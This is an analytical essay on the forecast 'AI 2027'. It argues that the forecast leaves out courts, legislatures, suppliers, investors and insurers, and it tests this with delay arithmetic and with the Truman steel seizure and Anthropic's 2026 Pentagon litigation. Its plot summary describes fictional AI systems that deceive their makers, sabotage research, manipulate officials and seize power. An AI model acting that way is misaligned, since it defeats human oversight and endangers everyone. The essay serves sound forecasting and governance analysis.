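# Courts, legislatures, allies, suppliers, investors and insurers: the actors missing from dated AI scenarios

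## What dated AI scenarios are and who acts in them

A dated AI scenario is a narrative forecast that gives a month or year for events in the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Each event follows from earlier ones. For example, a company finishes a new model in January, and a foreign government steals it in February. Courts, legislatures, allied governments, chip makers, investors and insurers all have some power over the companies that build AI, but in the best-known dated scenario, none of them makes a decision that changes the outcome.

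Planners have long used sets of scenarios that describe several possible futures side by side. CFG, a European think tank, gives the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's pathways, each with modelled social and economic figures. It contrasts such sets with "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 story by the American researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that follows one detailed timeline. A set is better for planners who want a policy that works in many futures, but the writer of a single timeline has to say who acts, on what date, and what happens as a result, so readers can see which actors are missing.

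*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), Kokotajlo's second dated scenario, made the form famous. It describes the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every kind of thinking, in entries that run from mid-2025 to 2030. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance.

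### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Five people published the scenario on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project, the small research nonprofit behind it. The other four are Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger; Thomas Larsen; and Romeo Dean.

They started from the present and wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and wrote that until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started over many times until they had a story they found plausible. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. The first one they finished was a catastrophe, so they wrote a second branch from roughly the same premises to show a more hopeful outcome. That branch was harder to write because they had to reach a good result from a bad starting position.

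AI 2027 draws on expert interviews, background research and trend extrapolation. Its forecasts through the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and test scores. From 2027 on, AI systems in the story speed up AI research itself, which the authors warn makes everything after that point much harder to predict. In the central stretch, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks, and they thought this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster than the scenario shows.

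In the first footnote of the web edition, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors describe the story as "something like our mode", meaning their single most likely course of events, which can still be improbable. Their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was somewhat later than the year in the title, though they disagreed about how much later. They also say they were not recommending the course of events they described. They hoped it would not happen, and they invited critics to write their own scenarios.

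### The plot

OpenBrain is a fictional American frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Its rivals trail by three to nine months. Its executives bet on using AI to do AI research, and by early 2026 a model called Agent-1 helps the company make a week and a half's worth of algorithmic progress in one week. China's leadership reacts in mid-2026 by starting to merge the country's AI researchers into a single effort under a fictional company, DeepCent, which has only a fraction of the world's compute (the chips and processing power used to train and run AI models).

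Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and triples OpenBrain's research pace. The company decides not to release it. About 200 OpenBrain staff, 50 American officials and the Chinese spies inside the firm know what it can do. In February OpenBrain shows the model to the government, and soon afterwards Chinese agents steal its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in return, but the attacks do no serious damage.

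In March, Agent-3 writes software better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. In July the company announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a smaller version, Agent-3-mini, to the public. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking at about fifty times human speed and making a year of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that training has left it with goals other than the ones its makers wrote down. It plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. OpenBrain's researchers find signs of sabotage and describe their concerns in an internal memo.

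In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks that memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, Congress sends out subpoenas, and foreign leaders call for a pause. The White House, already nervous, expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The evidence against Agent-4 is worrying but circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using the model, and the story splits at this point.

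In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, whose one aim is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 uses charm to win the American government's trust and, during 2028, takes over running much of the economy and the arms build-up. A Chinese system does the same in Beijing. In 2029 the two AIs broker a peace between their countries. The treaty gives power to a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

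In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the links between copies of Agent-4, brings in dozens of outside researchers, catches the model in contradictory lies and shuts it down. It then builds Safer-1 to Safer-4, a series of systems whose reasoning humans can at first read. To protect the American lead, the president invokes the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and moves the compute of rival American companies to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, this time on humanity's side, and makes a deal with its misaligned Chinese counterpart. The vice president wins the November election, and around 2030 an AI-assisted coup ends Communist Party rule in China. People live well, most countries end up under a world government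 that the United States plainly controls, and a very small group controls the AIs.

On the committee's arithmetic, two members changing their minds make the difference between survival and extinction.

### Deciding, reacting and absent actors

The actors in a scenario fall into three groups, according to how they affect the story. A deciding actor is a person or body whose choice changes what happens next. A reacting actor protests, investigates or pays, but does not change what happens next. An absent actor does not appear, or appears only as background. The table applies these categories to the narrative of *AI 2027*, with the four main deciding actors first.

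| Actor | Part in the story | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's leadership | Builds the Agents; sits on the committee | Deciding |
| President and White House | Back OpenBrain; create the committee | Deciding |
| China's leadership | Merges research; orders the theft | Deciding |
| AI systems | Deceive, bargain, take over or obey | Deciding |
| Courts | Named, but never rule | Absent |
| Congress | Subpoenas; payments to displaced workers | Reacting |
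| State legislatures | One footnote, as a source of laws to pre-empt | Absent |
| Allied governments | Uninformed, then outraged | Reacting |
| European Union | One footnote; European leaders protest | Absent as a lawmaker |
| Chip makers and their suppliers | Supply chips; make no choices | Absent |
| Investors, lenders and stock markets | Pay in and profit | Reacting |
| Insurers and liability | No insurer or damages claim appears | Absent |

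A few people outside the four main groups do change events. The clearest case is the whistleblower, whose leak causes the public crisis in which the White House creates the committee. Rival American developers come close to changing events in July 2027, when they press for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because the president is already on OpenBrain's side.

Some of the labels are close calls. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes as it does partly because of "immense public pressure", so outsiders do affect the vote. Congress is still labelled a reacting actor because the narrative doesn't link that pressure to a hearing or subpoena. In March 2028, the committee gives both political parties equal access to its AI because it expects Congress, the public and the courts to object to anything else. Congress and the courts therefore influence the committee without acting,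 but this influence concerns the fairness of an election and comes five months after the vote that separates the two endings.

### Why the cast is so small

Kokotajlo and colleagues give their reason in the entry for February 2027. They write that OpenBrain wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch because it is "basically the only actor that can stop them ...". In a footnote, they explain why Congress and the courts could not: "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop." (POTUS is the president.) The footnote also lists what the company stands to gain from the White House: less red tape, help with security, federal action to override state laws, and perhaps measures against its competitors.

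This single argument for setting aside two of the three branches of the American government combines claims of quite different strength.

Whether a body is too slow depends on its response time and the critical window. Response time runs from when the body learns of a matter to when it acts in a way that binds others. The critical window is the period during which an outside actor could still change the ending. In the race ending, the window closes at about the end of December 2027, which according to the narrative was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. The White House is briefed on Agent-2 in February, so it has ten months. Congress reads about Agent-4 in a newspaper in October, so it has two months, or a matter of weeks if the committee's vote is the real deadline. If Congress had been briefed in February, it would have had about five times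 as long. Much of what is attributed to slowness in the footnote therefore results from OpenBrain's secrecy, which the company and the White House choose in the story.

The secrecy is not total either, since OpenBrain publicly announces in July, three months before the leak, that it has achieved AGI. A legislature that believed the announcement could have started work that summer. AI 2027's explanation, as far as it gives one, is that politicians and the press keep underestimating the pace of progress and that the public debate is a muddle. That may well be right, but it is a guess about attention, which an early scare could change even if it could not change the length of a legislative calendar.

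In the scenario's October entry, Congress does not accept the case for racing on, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. This fits badly with the claim that Congress would defer to the president, so by that point the argument has to rest mostly on division and delay.

When the White House in AI 2027 first considers seizing rival companies' data centres, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors warn in a footnote of "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resist. The footnote does not discuss the courts any further. American courts can act only when somebody brings a case, and in the slowdown ending the executives, who would have the best case, accept token payments and seats in the new project and file no lawsuits.

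The narrative's stated reason for including so few actors applies only to Congress and the courts. There is no comparable reason for leaving out chip makers, lenders and insurers, though not every omission needs a justification, since a story that included every institution would be unreadable.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The same group, the AI Futures Project, published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. Its announcement calls the work a recommendation, not a prediction: it shows what the authors think should happen, and they consider it plausible enough to aim for. Four of the five *AI 2027* authors are named on *AI 2040*, along with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. In this scenario superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments hold it back until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor, describes the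 central move: a US president proposes a joint system of AI regulation to China, and China agrees. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8% of Americans in the scenario are in paid work by the mid-2030s. According to a summary by SmarterX, an AI education firm, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little, and AI becomes the biggest topic of the 2028 presidential race. Other countries have at least a nominal place. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the authors' call for a deal "between all major world powers", although Washington and Beijing verify the slowdown at its core. The decisive choice again falls to a president and to China's leaders. But in a recommendation, the choice of lead actors is partly a choice of whom to persuade, so Congress's small part in *AI 2040* is weaker evidence of what the authors expect from it than the footnote in *AI 2027*.

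## How leaving an actor out changes a date or an ending

A dated scenario that leaves out an actor will have the wrong date if that actor would have delayed or sped up some step. It will have the wrong ending if the actor would have changed a decision while people could still make one. An actor can have a large effect on either the date or the ending and little effect on the other. A two-year delay may only postpone the same catastrophe, while a well-timed injunction could prevent it but move the date by only a few weeks.

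### Adding up the delays

Suppose several outside events could hold up AI development during the period a scenario covers, such as a court order, a new law or a break in the supply of chips. Give event i a probability pᵢ of happening and a delay dᵢ if it does. The expected delay, which is the average over all the ways the period could go, is the sum

p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

If the events are independent, meaning that one of them happening makes the others no more and no less likely, the chance that none of them happens is the product

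(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

That is the probability of an undisturbed path, before anyone asks whether the technical forecasts are right.

In an illustrative case with invented numbers, five independent events each have a 15% chance of happening, and each would add nine months. Each contributes 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 months to the expected delay, for a total of 6.75 months. The chance that none of them happens is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. A forecaster who considered the events one at a time would be right to bet against each, yet there is a 56% chance that at least one happens. The most likely delay is zero, but the median is nine months because the chance of no delay is less than half.

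The five events are probably not independent, though. In *AI 2027*, the October leak brings subpoenas from Congress, protests from allies and a new White House committee within the same month. In the extreme case, either all five events happen or none do. The expected delay is still 6.75 months, because expected delays add up whether or not the events are linked, but there is now a 15% chance of a 45-month delay and an 85% chance of no delay.

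| Events that happen | Total delay | Chance if independent | Chance if fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44% | 85% |
| One | 9 months | 39% | 0% |
| Two | 18 months | 14% | 0% |
| Three or four | 27 or 36 months | 3% | 0% |
| All five | 45 months | Under 0.01% | 15% |

A scenario that leaves out five unrelated events will often be somewhat early, while one that leaves out five linked events will usually be on time but occasionally almost four years early.

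The sum is also correct only if the delays follow one another. If a court order and a new law stop the same work during the same nine months, they delay it by nine months rather than eighteen. With complete overlap, the expected delay in the example falls to 5 months for independent events and to 1.35 months for fully linked ones.

Some actors speed AI up, so they count as negative delays in the sum. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, for example, the president moves rival companies' compute to OpenBrain. If the example includes a sixth independent event, with a 15% chance of bringing everything forward by nine months, the expected delay drops from 6.75 to 5.4 months. The scenario's original date is then closer to the expected date, but its sequence of events is less likely, because the chance that nothing disturbs it drops from 44% to 38%.

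A very long delay can matter even when it is improbable. If an international deal like the one in *AI 2040* added nine years, a one-in-sixteen chance of such a deal would raise the expected delay by 6.75 months, as much as all five events in the example combined, but would hardly change the median.

### Shocks that slow more than they speed

Max Harms makes one of the clearest arguments that *AI 2027* is too fast, though he shares its pessimism. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he calls the scenario's path to humans losing control "unrealistically smooth". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, published the essay in April 2025 as his personal view. Harms still thinks humans will most likely lose control of the Earth in about 2028, and he considers the race ending the only realistic one of the scenario's two endings.

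He argues that any real stretch of thirty months would contain wild turns, such as tariffs on AI chips, a major terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, a crucial chief executive exposed as a criminal, or harsh regulation from Congress. Some, such as a hardware breakthrough, would speed AI up, but not by as much as firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation could slow it down.

One reason to believe Harms is that if superintelligence is thirty months away, it can arrive at most thirty months early, while a delay has no upper limit. But the formula multiplies the size of each shock by its probability, and Harms gives no probabilities for the shocks he lists. Frequent small boosts, such as money arriving sooner than anyone forecast, could cancel out a rare long delay. His argument therefore shows that the largest errors will be on the late side, but does not establish how far the average lies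 from 2027.

He puts the most likely date at the end of 2027 and the median at around 2030 or 2031. Forecasts on two public sites, Metaculus and Manifold, had much the same shape at the time, with a peak in or at the end of 2027 and a median in 2031. Missing institutions don't explain the whole gap of three or four years, because uncertainty about the technology also pushes the median later.

Harms also blames the method of asking "what would happen next" at each step. It invites the planning fallacy, in which a builder, for example, pictures every stage going normally and so estimates a total time that is far too short. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, illustrates the statistics behind this in episode 50 of Daniel Filan's interview podcast *AXRP* (2026). His median date was 2032 for an AI that fully automates coding and 2035 for AGI, but his median for the time between them was only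 about 1.25 years. Each stage has a small chance of taking very long, and those chances add up in the total. Adding typical steps together therefore gives a date that is too early, even before accounting for any court or legislature.

In his month-by-month review of the scenario for MIRI, Harms expects less deliberate action from institutions than Kokotajlo and his co-authors do. He thinks governments will still be mostly oblivious in July 2027. He expects many respectable people to call the *New York Times* hyperbolic after the October leak, and notes that if 20% of Americans name AI as the country's biggest problem, most people still don't take it seriously. The delays in his version come largely from accidents and friction, including a possible blockade of Taiwan that disrupts chip supplies. An institution's delay in the formula can therefore be large even if nobody inside it decided to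 slow AI down.

### Modal paths and conditional forecasts

The natural reply to Harms is that a most likely path should leave out individually unlikely events. Kokotajlo and colleagues repeated in November 2025 that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median.

The illustrative example supports this reply. The undisturbed path has a probability of 44%, while the path on which one particular event happens and the other four don't has a probability of 8%. Someone who can tell only one story should tell the undisturbed one, since each alternative that specifies which events happen is much less likely. Harms accepts this, saying that adding a few strange events would make the scenario's strangeness more realistic but its particulars less so. Still, the probability that at least one of the five events disturbs the path is 56%.

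Lifland concedes much of this on AXRP. He says that if something extreme has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who picks the most likely outcome month by month will never include it. Over the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027, a 3% monthly chance gives an average of one extreme event and a 63% chance of at least one. Lifland says he and his coauthors tried to avoid this problem but probably didn't go far enough. He adds that if a scenario includes more extreme events, critics can call each one absurd, and they will probably be right about that specific event.

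This defence has a limit that neither side mentions. It works for shocks unrelated to the plot, like a tariff in 2026, but much less well for reactions that the plot provokes, which include most of what courts, legislatures and insurers might do. In July 2027 OpenBrain announces AGI and releases a model that outside testers find scarily good at guiding amateurs towards a biological weapon, while 60% of the public disapproves of the company. Given these events, the probability of a lawsuit or a bill is surely far above 15%, so the modal path would include such a reaction. A writer who gives the reaction no effect needs a further argument that it comes too late or achieves nothing.

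Kokotajlo's group states its later forecasts as conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Such a forecast can correctly leave out everyone who might slow AI down, because it assumes that they don't. But its date is closer to the earliest date at which the event is reasonably likely than to the date when readers should expect it. The condition also already includes the help of actors who speed AI up, so anyone who wants an unconditional date has to correct only for missing sources of delay, and each correction makes the date later.

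Lifland's forecast includes some outside limits. He told AXRP that if AGI doesn't arrive soon, progress will slow because investment, chip production and the number of researchers can't keep growing at their present rates. That slowdown is one reason his range for automated coding runs from about the end of 2027, at the 20th percentile, to the late 2030s or 2040, at the 75th. But he describes slower growth in money and chips without including any decisions by lenders or chip makers.

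The authors' median dates for AGI have moved later since *AI 2027* was published, but their most likely years have moved less. In the same interview, recorded before *AI 2040* came out, Lifland said Kokotajlo's median was 2030, compared with 2028 at publication. He put the most likely year at 2028 or 2029 and said Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance to AGI by the end of 2027. He also warned that recent progress might move these dates earlier.

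### How fast the world has followed the scenario

Kokotajlo's group also estimated that actual progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 it said the figure was "more like 75%".

These percentages are easier to grasp as dates. The scenario puts the first superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At a steady 65% of the scenario's pace, the same progress would take 35 months, until March 2028. At 75%, it would take about 31 months, until autumn 2027. The conversion is rough because the scenario's later speed depends on AI systems doing AI research, so an early shortfall could grow.

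A single percentage can't show why progress fell short, because slow institutions, weaker algorithms, late data centres and an overoptimistic model would all produce the same 65%. Attributing part of the shortfall to an institution would require a dated act by that institution and a dated step that the act delayed. On AXRP, Lifland credits two critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, with finding problems in the model behind the timelines forecast, but those problems concern how fast AI improves rather than institutions. The grades are therefore decent evidence that *AI 2027* was somewhat fast, but very little evidence about the actors it leaves out.

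### Whether an actor can act in time

An actor can change the ending only if it responds before the critical window closes. In the race ending, the window closes at the end of 2027, about two months after the October leak and about five months after OpenBrain's July announcement and public release. If the real deadline is the Oversight Committee's vote, an actor has a few weeks from the leak, or about three months from the July announcement and release.

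Response times vary, so the test gives a probability rather than a yes or no. A hypothetical legislature that has the same chance of acting each month, and a 50% chance of acting within six months, would act within two months 21% of the time and within five months 44% of the time. If it had learned about Agent-2 in February, when the White House did, it would act before the window closed in more than two thirds of cases. These probabilities differ only because the legislature has more time to act in some cases than in others. A court that can issue an emergency order long before its final judgment would be more likely to act in time with the same notice.

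The July figure needs a caveat because Agent-4 doesn't exist until September, so nobody can act in July on evidence that it is deceiving its makers. People can act instead on the announcement of AGI and the testers' findings about biological weapons. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the rival companies' push for regulation that month "too late", but the rivals have five months in the scenario's timeline. They fail because the president supports OpenBrain.

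Secrecy shortens the time outsiders have to respond, but Harms doubts that it would last. He expects models as capable as Agent-2 to be on the market in about May 2027, because AI companies need public releases to attract staff and investors. That would give outsiders about seven months. The scenario's speed matters more. It allows nine months from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, whereas Lifland, who co-wrote it, told AXRP that his median for roughly the same stretch was two years, counting from a slightly easier coding milestone. If everything in the plot stretched in proportion, the two months after the leak would become more than five, and the five months after the July release would become thirteen. The claim that other branches of government are too slow is therefore much weaker on Lifland's median than on the scenario's timeline.

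Even if an actor intervenes in time, the effect depends on which companies it delays and when. DeepCent is only two months behind, so a court order that stopped only OpenBrain for nine months would put the Chinese company well ahead. The committee hears this same argument for continuing to race. A chip shortage that slowed both companies would not give DeepCent the same advantage. A nine-month delay in 2026 would mostly push later events back, but the same delay just after researchers find signs of sabotage would give them nine months to investigate.

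How much those months would help depends on how hard it is to make an AI system's goals match its makers' intentions. In the hopeful ending, a slowdown of a few months is enough. Lifland says on AXRP that the authors tried for some time to write a good ending that didn't rely on solving the problem in two or three months, but couldn't make one seem realistic because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were too hard to justify. An outside actor able to hold back both countries for nine months would justify the longer slowdown such an ending needs. Harms also thinks a later date would improve the odds of a good outcome, and he recalls Kokotajlo saying on another podcast that he was much less worried about superintelligence built after 2030.

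### Defences that stand still

Harms's objection changes the date but leaves the catastrophe in place. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, disputes the ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expects superhuman AI later than 2027 but sets that debate aside. He argues that the scenario lets the leading AI gain almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. That assumption conflicts with the scenario's own forecast that, even in the bad ending, medicine will have cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

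Buterin's main example is the biological attack at the end of the race branch, in which the weapons spread quietly before a chemical spray triggers them. He lists defences that people are already developing: better ventilation and ultraviolet light to clean indoor air, sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses, tests that detect infection within hours, and treatments that strengthen the immune system. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of four, immediate quarantine by three and a modest immune boost by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he reckons is enough to stop even measles from spreading. He argues that the second strongest AI can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by 2030 if the strongest can cover fields with factories by then.

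The defences might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose, even if they only created a good chance that its attack would partly fail.

Buterin names three conditions for this to work. First, local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security. Second, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. He thinks this is achievable because software developers with strong AI could find the flaws in their code before releasing it. Third, Consensus-1 must not control public information so completely that nobody sees a reason to prepare. He proposes that people use their own AI systems, loyal to them, to check what they are told.

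The story's answer lies in the first condition. By 2030 the American and Chinese systems have merged into Consensus-1, so the second-strongest AI is no longer a separate party, and the merged system has captured the political institutions that might have ordered the sensors and filters. Lifland, who was describing the plot on AXRP rather than replying to Buterin, calls disaster "overdetermined" once misaligned systems run everything and everyone defers to them. The bioweapon is just the method used in the story. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, since keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. Better air filters alone therefore wouldn't prevent disaster in the race ending. Buterin's defenses would have to work earlier, by preventing that deference.

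How long the critical window stays open depends on whether anyone outside OpenBrain and DeepCent keeps strong AI of their own. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, American companies have 70% of the world's compute in August 2027, including OpenBrain's 20%, and China has 10%. This leaves 50% with OpenBrain's American rivals and 20% with the rest of the world, so the outsiders have plenty of hardware but lack a current model. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the leader's advantage to compound as its AI systems improve themselves, while Harms expects the leading companies to stay within about two months of one another. If Harms is right, several independent groups could build the defences Buterin describes, and the window might stay open until 2030 instead of closing in December 2027.

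Buterin admits that getting everyone to adopt such defences would be very difficult on a short timeline. Failing that, he thinks politicians, civil servants and key company staff should at least have trustworthy AI to advise them. In *AI 2027*, the most powerful members of Congress and the cabinet do have an AI adviser by December 2027, but it is Agent-5, which most of them talk to for hours every day.

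## Courts

The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* depends on five companies deciding not to sue. After the Oversight Committee votes to slow down, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five main American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that this succeeds because the companies don't challenge it in court. The extra compute protects the American lead while OpenBrain builds a safer model.

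The scenario's other reason for leaving judges out, given in a footnote, is that they are too slow and too deferential to the president. President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 and the AI company Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon in 2026 are real tests of those claims.

### What a court needs before it can act

A plaintiff in an American federal court needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. The plaintiff also has to know what the defendant did. A judge's order works only if the losing side obeys it, since the marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the executive branch.

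Judges can intervene before a case ends. A preliminary injunction orders someone to do something, or to stop, until the case is over. To get one, a plaintiff must normally show that it will probably win, that it would meanwhile suffer harm that money could not later repair, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favour an injunction. A stay suspends a decision while a court reviews it, and the test for granting one is much the same. An appeals court can also stay a lower court's injunction, which allows the disputed act to go ahead. A judgment ends the case in that court and can cancel a government decision permanently, subject to appeal.

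A court's response time therefore usually ends with the injunction, provided no higher court suspends it.

### Eight weeks in 1952

On 8 April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and a steel strike due within hours, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners went to court immediately. A district judge, David Pine, issued a preliminary injunction on 29 April, but the appeals court stayed it the next day and the government kept the mills. The Supreme Court heard argument on 12 and 13 May and ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* on 2 June, 55 days after the order. Truman gave the mills back, and the strike he had tried to prevent lasted more than seven weeks.

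If AI companies sued at that speed, they would have a court's answer well before superintelligence arrives in the hopeful ending. That happens in April 2028, about six months after the committee's vote.

The precedent is less helpful on the law. Truman did not rely on any statute when he seized the steel mills. The Defense Production Act then let the president requisition property, but his lawyers called that route too cumbersome for the crisis. Justice Robert Jackson, in a concurring opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. He put Truman in the weakest position. The president in *AI 2027* invokes a statute and so would claim to be in the strongest position.

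The dispute would then be about what the Act allows. Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953, but the surviving provisions let the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The rivals would call a forced sale of their compute a requisition under another name, the government would call it an allocation, and either side could win.

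Rivals who simply copied the steel companies' constitutional claim might lose. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. According to a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, in the space of two months three panels of the federal appeals court in Washington extended that rule to bar separation-of-powers claims where the plaintiffs also allege, or could have alleged, that officials exceeded the discretion a statute gave them. The post argues that this reading departs from the Supreme Court's. Even so, a lawyer for the rivals would do better to start from the text of the Act.

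### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The Defense Production Act also came up in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met the company on 24 February and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners, or he might use the Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

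On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and some began cutting off access that day. A little over an hour after Trump's order, Hegseth chose the label and barred all companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two different statutes. Anthropic filed two challenges, one that went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco and one that went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Most of the Washington dates below come from the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

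| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 27 February |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic files both cases | 10 |
| 26 March | Lin grants a preliminary injunction | 27 |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit refuses a stay but speeds up the case | 40 |
| 19 May | D.C. Circuit hears argument | 81 |
| 27 August | Lin gives final judgment for Anthropic | 181 |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation, 2–1 | 210 |
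| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | 228 |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing | 264 |

Lin issued her injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, and Pine issued his 21 days after Truman's order. A judge can therefore halt a public act of the executive branch in three or four weeks, well within the two months between the October leak and the close of the critical window in *AI 2027*. Final rulings are less reliably fast. The Supreme Court issued one in eight weeks in 1952, but Lin took six months and the D.C. Circuit nearly seven. The objection that courts are too slow is fair for a final ruling in a case like Anthropic's, but mostly wrong for an injunction.

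Even so, three weeks could be too long, because the president in the scenario could transfer control of the rivals' data centres in an afternoon, before any hearing. A judge could later order the chips returned, but couldn't undo a training run that OpenBrain had already finished on them.

Ordinary suits between companies move far more slowly. In 2020 Thomson Reuters sued Ross, a legal research startup, for training its AI system on Westlaw headnotes, which summarize the legal points in court decisions. Thomson Reuters won, which rules out one way of building such a system, at least in the states that the Third Circuit covers. But the court did not deny the request for a rehearing until 2 December 2026, and by then Ross was defunct (Moreno, 2026, *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*).

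### How far judges defer

Lin and the D.C. Circuit worked from the same underlying facts and reached opposite results. Lin accepted that judges owe deference on national security, then compared the government's stated fears with its conduct. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three disputed acts. It had since backed away from the memo's central claim, that Anthropic kept a back door into Claude after delivery. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. The day after the formal designation, his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a contract, saying "we are very close here".

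Lin's order held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand, and exceeded its statutory authority. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) adds that any one of these grounds would have supported the result. Lin made her injunction permanent and refused to pause it even briefly, but she rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim, citing *Dalton*.

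The D.C. Circuit was more cautious from the start. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the April order refusing a stay, in which the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the military's AI supply during an armed conflict. The judges did not decide the Justice Department's argument that the statute gave them no power to grant a stay, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

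Those two formed the majority in September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person". The majority said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions but held that a supplier with good intentions can still be a risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as writing that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

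The D.C. Circuit majority also set the government an easier test. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read ambiguous wording in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had looked at a similar episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Both courts found that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures, but only the D.C. Circuit called the error harmless.

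Of the four judges who decided the merits, two sided with the company and two with the government. Republican presidents nominated all three members of the Washington panel, so party doesn't explain the split there. The dissenter, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute required malicious intent. She had also sat on the panel that refused the stay in April. That is only one case, but it suggests that even a judge who later rules against the government may hesitate to do so quickly, and courts in *AI 2027* would have time only for quick rulings.

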